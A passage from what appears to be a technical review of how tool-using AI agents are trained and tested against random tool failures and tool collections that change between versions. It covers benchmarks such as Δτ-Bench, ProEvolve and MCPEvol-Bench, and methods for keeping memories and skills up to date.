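The different tests explain part of the conflict, but not all of it, because NoisyAgent also did slightly better on clean tasks. A second difference is how many attempts remain undisturbed. A failure rate of 10% sounds mild, but it applies to every call. The recordings that prepared Wu and colleagues' agent averaged 9.2 calls. At that length, the chance that an attempt meets at least one failure is

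1 − (1 − p)^9.2

which is about 38% when p is 0.05 and 62% when p is 0.10. NoisyAgent never disturbs more than half of the attempts.

Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures prevented the agent from completing enough plans to learn from. A rough calculation shows this is plausible. Their 3B model succeeded in 12.2% of test tasks before reinforcement learning. If all requests were equally hard and the agent never recovered from a failure, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight plans would be 65% without failures, 47% at a failure rate of 5% and 32% at 10%. Partial credit for plans that met some of the rules would have reduced this effect.

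NoisyAgent's groups are less exposed to this problem. Chen and colleagues give both 32 and 64 as the number of attempts per task, and even with 32, at least 16 are clean. The untrained 8B model succeeds on 13.75% of clean delivery tasks. At that rate, again assuming equal difficulty, 16 clean attempts would include at least one success about 91% of the time.

If this explanation is right, removing the clean attempts from NoisyAgent should hurt it as frequent failures hurt the travel planner, and it did. The version with noise in every attempt scored 14.75% on clean delivery tasks, compared with 21.25% for training without noise.

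Bench2Robust pooled all the attempts in each group when calculating advantages, although half were free of failures. Training still left the model's score in an undisturbed environment almost unchanged. Calculating advantages separately for the two halves may help an agent learn more from noise, but it doesn't seem necessary to avoid lowering that score.

ToolRL-DR-Full used no unaltered examples in training, yet it lost no accuracy on undisturbed tasks. This still fits the explanation, because the alterations were in the prompt, so all the attempts in a group had the same one, and none of them stopped the agent from making the correct call. Training therefore needs a steady supply of successes, which can come from clean attempts or from attempts with disturbances that the agent can overcome from the start.

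The travel planner's failures should have been easy to overcome. At a 10% failure rate, an agent that retried each failed call once would see two failures in a row on only 1% of calls, so about 91% of its attempts would lose nothing except a few extra calls. The damage at that rate suggests that the agent was slow to learn to retry failed calls, or never learned.

The agent's instructions may have discouraged it from retrying. The error message, that the tool "is not available", sounds permanent, and the prompt requires the agent to treat all tool output as authoritative and complete. An agent that follows this instruction will stop looking for a hotel and submit a plan without one. The successful recordings also probably contained no examples of retrying after such an error, because Wu and colleagues introduced the failures only in the second stage.

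The studies also differ in model size, tasks and rewards, so these explanations need a direct test. A developer could repeat the travel experiment at a 10% failure rate, testing three changes one at a time: keep half of the attempts free of failures, calculate advantages separately, and add to the error message that the fault may be temporary. If only the third change restored the score, the wording of the error would matter more than the amount of noise.

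### Why retrying fails when a change lasts

If a tool call fails at random 10% of the time, retrying up to twice after a first failure will get the result in 99% of cases, but retrying doesn't help if the tool is permanently unavailable.

In Bench2Robust, some routes stay blocked, so each further error makes it more likely that the fault is lasting, and an agent can learn when to stop retrying and switch. But if training contains only temporary faults, the chance that a fault is lasting stays at zero no matter how many times a call fails. The best policy under that training is to retry the call, or give up once retrying is no longer worthwhile, and never to search for a new address. In the booking example, such an agent would keep calling db-1 and never look for db-2.

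Training only on false readings in ordinary replies could teach an agent to dismiss evidence that should make it re-plan. Suppose an agent reads a fare of 120 euros and later reads 190. In NoisyAgent's environment, the fare itself has not changed, so one of the readings must be wrong. An agent trained there could reasonably distrust the second and keep its plan. But if the price has really changed, the second reading is correct and the plan is out of date.

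A third reading would usually show whether the fare had really changed, because random noise is unlikely to produce the same wrong fare twice, while a real change would persist. To learn to take that extra reading, an agent needs training in which some surprising readings are false and others are true, and the checker rewards it for finding out which. None of the three experiments included both.

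## Tool collections that change between tasks

When an agent works with the same tools for months, most changes to them will happen between tasks. The tools then stay the same during each task, but the agent's notes and stored procedures may have been written for an earlier version.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran weekly tests for three months on real servers that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a net loss of about 3% of the working servers per week. At that rate, a working server has about a 0.15% chance of dropping out during an eight-hour task and about an 80% chance of doing so within a year. Many of these servers are probably small projects that nobody maintains, so a company's own tools should last longer. But tools that last also change. In the published code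 of 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%.

### Six versions of the same services

*Experience Rot* showed that one changed field can mislead an agent that has earlier experience. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a collection of 800 to 900 tools. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains and six successive versions of the tools. Each update retires 15% to 24% of the tools and adds or modifies many others. The version never changes during a task.

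A language model creates the versions by renaming tools or changing their parameters, splitting one tool into several, or merging several into one. Qiao and colleagues keep a change only if it preserves what the old tools could do, and accept a new version only if agents can still reach every original capability. The old tools may stay alongside the new ones or disappear. Some tool descriptions also become incomplete or out of date.

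Suppose a user wants to book a singer for a wedding. Artist booking is one of the benchmark's domains, but the tools below are invented for illustration.

| Version | Change | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `find_artists`, `check_availability`, `create_booking` |
| 2 | `reserve_artist` combines the last two steps, and the old tools remain | `find_artists`, `reserve_artist` |
| 3 | `search_artist_ids` and `get_artist_profile` replace `find_artists` | `search_artist_ids`, `get_artist_profile`, `reserve_artist` |

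An agent that learned the three calls of version 1 would still succeed in version 2 but miss the shortcut. In version 3, its first call would fail.

Qiao and colleagues find the shortest path by dynamic programming. Number the task's original steps from 1 to n, and let D(k) be the fewest calls that complete the first k steps, with D(0) = 0. Then

D(k) = min over j < k of [ D(j) + c(j, k) ]

where c(j, k) is the fewest calls with which the current tools can perform steps j + 1 to k as one block. If they can't, it is infinite. In version 2, D(1) = 1 and D(2) = 2. The third step then needs either one more call after D(2) or one call to `reserve_artist` after D(1), so D(3) = 2. Qiao and colleagues replay the paths they find and keep only those that work.

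An agent's efficiency score is zero if it fails. If it succeeds, the score is the length of the shortest path divided by the number of calls it made, up to a maximum of 1. The agent that repeats its old three calls in version 2 gets 0.67, because two calls would have been enough. The score can therefore show that a successful agent missed an improvement. Success rates didn't show this for Balloch's agents that kept walking around the harmless lava.

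### What the models and their skills achieved

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best when running GPT-5.5, completing 42.27% of tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.65%, and GPT-5.5 without Codex 31.74%.

These models had no experience of earlier versions, so the low scores don't show that old habits misled them. Finding the right tools was a major difficulty. Codex retrieved 90% of the tools on the shortest path, but only a fifth of the tools it retrieved were on that path. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often when the experimenters gave it only the relevant current tools. Giving it the shortest path as well brought no further improvement, so the remaining failures probably came mostly from using the tools incorrectly.

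Agents can draw on past experience through *skills*, written instructions that they store and reuse. Qiao and colleagues compared four methods that write skills automatically from earlier work, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. Every method beat the no-skills baseline on version 1, but AutoSkill fell below it on versions 3 and 5. On tasks whose shortest path had grown longer in version 3, AutoSkill and EvoSkill both had an efficiency score of zero, compared with 11.11% without skills. Because 11.11% is one ninth, the group may have contained only a few tasks. SkillOpt had the highest success rate of the four on every version, but it used about three million tokens per task to write and refine its skills, two to three times as many as the others.

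Qiao and colleagues then built STEWARD, a manager that records which tools each skill needs. When a tool disappears, STEWARD deactivates the skills that depend on it but keeps them in case the tool returns. It edits the skill library using successful practice runs on the new version. During a task, it supplies tools together with matching skills, and the agent can ask for more.

STEWARD averaged 39.04% across the six versions, compared with 36.36% for SkillOpt. From version 2 onward, the other methods used 1.2 to 5.5 times as many maintenance tokens as STEWARD. The next table compares three ways to treat the same initial library when the tools change.

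| Library after version 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.90% | 39.60% |
| Rebuilt for each version | 34.61% | 38.99% |
| Edited for each version | 36.83% | 40.81% |

Editing the skill library worked better than rebuilding it and used 30 to 40% fewer tokens. But leaving the library unchanged lowered scores by only one to three points, even though each update retired at least 15% of the tools. Letting the agent search for more tools during a task raised success by 8.65 points, so access to the current tools seems to have mattered more than up-to-date skills. Adding skill search to tool search also raised the efficiency score by 11.41 points on tasks whose shortest path had grown longer.

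STEWARD practises on each new version before the test, so the results show how well it maintains its knowledge after an update, but not whether an agent would notice the update without help.

### Three other ways to generate versions

The benchmarks ProEvolve (Li and colleagues), *MCPEvol-Bench* and *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) also create linked versions of an environment. In ProEvolve, a simulated shop loses its address-book service.

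| Benchmark | What changes | What stays fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δτ-Bench, October 2026 | Tool names, parameters, splits and mergers | Users' requests and the required results | Best success rate of 42.3% |
| ProEvolve, March 2026 | New capabilities, shortcuts and removals | Everything an edit doesn't affect | GPT-5 falls from 77% to 45% after removals |
| MCPEvol-Bench, July 2026 | 11 kinds of change to 123 real servers | The tasks and the servers available for each | GPT-5.4's score falls by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4% |
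| EvoHarnessBench, September 2026 | More tools, skills or helper agents | The model and the earlier tasks | Worst losses on earlier tasks of 5.3% (tools), 4.0% (skills) and 34.7% (helpers) |

ProEvolve represents an environment as a graph. Each point is a kind of data, such as a user's ID or an order, and each link is a relation or a tool that leads from one point to another. An edit to the graph can add a capability, such as paying in instalments, add a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a user to their past purchases, or remove a capability. Software then updates the data, the tools and their tests to match. Li and colleagues apply the three kinds of edit in that order to produce 200 versions of a shop and 20 of an airline. The table shows the average share of a shop task's stages that each model completed.

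| Model | Original | After addition | After shortcut | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5 averaged 8.1 tool calls in the original shop and 20.6 after the tool removals. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated calls to the removed tools. They describe these comparisons as counterfactual, but they draw new tasks from each version of the shop, so different tasks may explain part of the change.

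They also gave agents experience from earlier versions, either as complete records or as summaries. Most models then made fewer calls but completed no more of the task, and often less. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from both formats. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with complete records and worse with summaries. In *Experience Rot*, however, notes did less harm than the full conversation, so neither format seems reliably safer.

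In MCPEvol-Bench, a language model edits the code of the servers that provide an agent's tools, making one kind of change per round while keeping the original functions working. Agents attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, then again after three and five rounds of changes. A judge model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points and rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13.

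One task asks for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. The updated tool still did this, but its description now pointed to another tool for looking up station codes. This led the agent to look up only one station in each city, so it missed the trains from all the other stations and its score fell from 10 to 5.

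These agents had no memory of the original servers either, so outdated experience can't explain the drop in scores. Part of the drop may occur because Liu and colleagues selected tasks that agents could complete on the original servers, and any other version would probably suit those tasks less well. Their check on real software is consistent with this, since three leading models scored 4.1 to 12.3% lower on *older* versions of the servers than on the current ones.

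EvoHarnessBench starts with the most commonly needed tools, skills or helper agents and adds rarer ones in stages. It never removes or alters anything, so every earlier task remains solvable. The 34.7% loss with helper agents may amount to only one or two tasks, because it comes from a set of 63 tasks of which the agent solved about three. In the benchmark's other set, the same agent solved 8.8% of tasks with all the helpers available and 6.5% with only the necessary ones. A larger set of tools also raised success in that set, from 26.0% to 30.2%, but nearly tripled the number of tokens.

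When adding helpers caused an agent to fail a task it had previously solved, it was more often because the agent stopped calling helpers it had used successfully before than because it wasted calls on the new ones. Ke and colleagues also found that an automatic method for improving the agent's code reached 18.5% when helpers arrived in stages and 20.3% when all of them were present from the start. Learning while the collection changes may therefore be harder than learning with a large, stable one.

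### Testing memories against the environment

An agent can keep its knowledge current by testing it. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats each memory as a hypothesis that may no longer be true. A memory records a situation, an action and its outcome. When the agent repeats the action in a similar situation, the software compares the new outcome with the recorded ones. If several new outcomes in a row are rare or absent in memory, the software repeats the action to collect fresh outcomes and replaces the old memories with them.

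If the environment always responds in the same way, one repeat is enough. For a random response with K possible outcomes, Yin and Du show that it is enough to make

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

repeats, where ε is the permitted total error in the estimated probabilities and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With two possible outcomes, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives 36 repeats. A game can allow that many, but most real services can't.

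Repeating an action can also do harm if it is a payment or a booking. In those cases, GLOVE hides the doubtful memory and waits until the agent meets the same situation again. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the agent recovered from two changes by episodes 32 and 54 with this method, compared with episodes 26 and 45 with immediate repeats.

GPT-4o with an ordinary memory completed 85% of its WebShop attempts before a change and none after it. With GLOVE, it completed 85% after the first change and 95% after a second. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and GPT-4o is an old model, but other models and kinds of memory showed similar gains.

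Another FrozenLake experiment shows why updating memories from ordinary experience may not be enough. After the first change, an agent learned that moving down led into a hole. A second change made that move safe, but the agent didn't try it in 381 moves, so it never corrected the memory. An action that the agent avoids produces no surprising outcome, so GLOVE has to test suspect memories deliberately. With 310 interactions each, GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best simpler method 18 times.

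GLOVE also needs a visible consequence to compare, so to catch silent changes like the calendar's, the recorded outcome must include a read-back.

### Treating a skill as a contract

A stored skill may contain many assumptions about software outside the agent's control. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, recommends monitoring the tools, data formats and interfaces that a skill depends on. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), Fan, Tian and colleagues built such a monitor, called SkillGuard.

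SkillGuard first extracts a skill's assumptions and decides which ones affect how the skill works. Suppose a skill installs version 2.1 of a package and also mentions version 2.1 in a comment. If that version disappears, the installation will fail, but the comment will do no harm, so only the installation's version requirement becomes part of the *contract*, the set of conditions that must hold for the skill to work.

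Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 281 cases with a relevant change and 599 without one. A monitor that checked every mentioned value raised false alarms 40% of the time, while SkillGuard raised none in the 599 cases. Its best version detected 76% of known changes when given descriptions of them. Finding unknown changes was harder. In a scan of 49 real skills, SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22 that were out of date and wrongly flagged 2 others.

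Knowing which contract broke also helps a model repair a skill. A model told only that a skill was stale fixed it in 10% of cases. When it was also told the broken assumption and its location, it fixed 78%. With a plain description of the change instead, it fixed 60%, which Fan and colleagues did not find significantly different from 78%. Their test checks that the new value has replaced the old one in the text, but doesn't run the repaired skill. All three attempts to handle a changed login method failed.

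Agents can also struggle to update instructions when they know what changed but many instructions depend on it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gives agents the official code changes from 105 releases of real software and asks them to update the matching skills. Six leading models scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that combines how many stale lines they changed with how many valid lines they left alone. Some missed entire files, and others rewrote too much.

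Maintaining a skill library can help even without drift. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a system that completed 79.5% of ALFWorld's household tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. The tasks presumably stayed the same, so the benefit probably came from removing or repairing poor skills.

### Switching versions during a task

None of the four benchmark studies trained a model's weights on its versions, but their generators could supply realistic changes for such training. A developer could start a task on one version, then use a trigger like STT-Arena's to switch to the next after the agent has used a tool that differs between them. This is difficult because the agent may already have done part of the work.

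Suppose a task requires `create_booking` and then `charge_deposit`, and a new version of the tool collection replaces both with `book_and_charge`. An agent that starts on the new version can finish in one call. But if the switch comes after an agent has created the booking, `book_and_charge` will create a second one, and no other tool can charge the deposit. Δτ-Bench checks that every capability survives, but that check would not rule out this problem because it doesn't cover half-finished work.

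The developer should therefore search again for a path that starts at the moment of the switch. If the agent has completed the first k steps, the new tools must be able to perform steps k + 1 to n without repeating any of the first k. If they can't, the developer can postpone the switch, keep the old tools for longer, or make the new tool recognise an existing booking. As in Δτ-Bench, replaying the path would confirm that it works, but the replay must start from the half-finished state.

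The agent's earlier results also have to remain usable after the switch. Δτ-Bench is probably the easiest of the four to adapt, because a task requires the same database changes in every version. ProEvolve can change the data fields as well as the tools, so its software would have to convert any records the agent had already created. An artist's ID that the agent found before the switch should still work afterwards, unless an expired ID is part of the test.

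Δτ-Bench's checker passes an attempt that makes all the required changes, even if the agent makes others as well, so it would count a double booking as a success. It would need to reject unwanted changes too, while still allowing the agent to cancel a mistaken booking.

Its efficiency score would be a risky training reward because every extra call lowers it. An agent that books the singer in three calls and uses a fourth to check the booking would score 0.75 instead of 1, so training would discourage checking. Ignoring read-only calls, as Gaia2's checker does, would remove that penalty.

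Finally, the generators would need to produce more silent changes, which alter what a call does without causing an error. Δτ-Bench's tools check each call against their current format, so many outdated calls return an error, and MCPEvol-Bench's edits are meant to keep old functions working. Like ToolEVO's training, switches of these kinds would not teach an agent to read back stored data.
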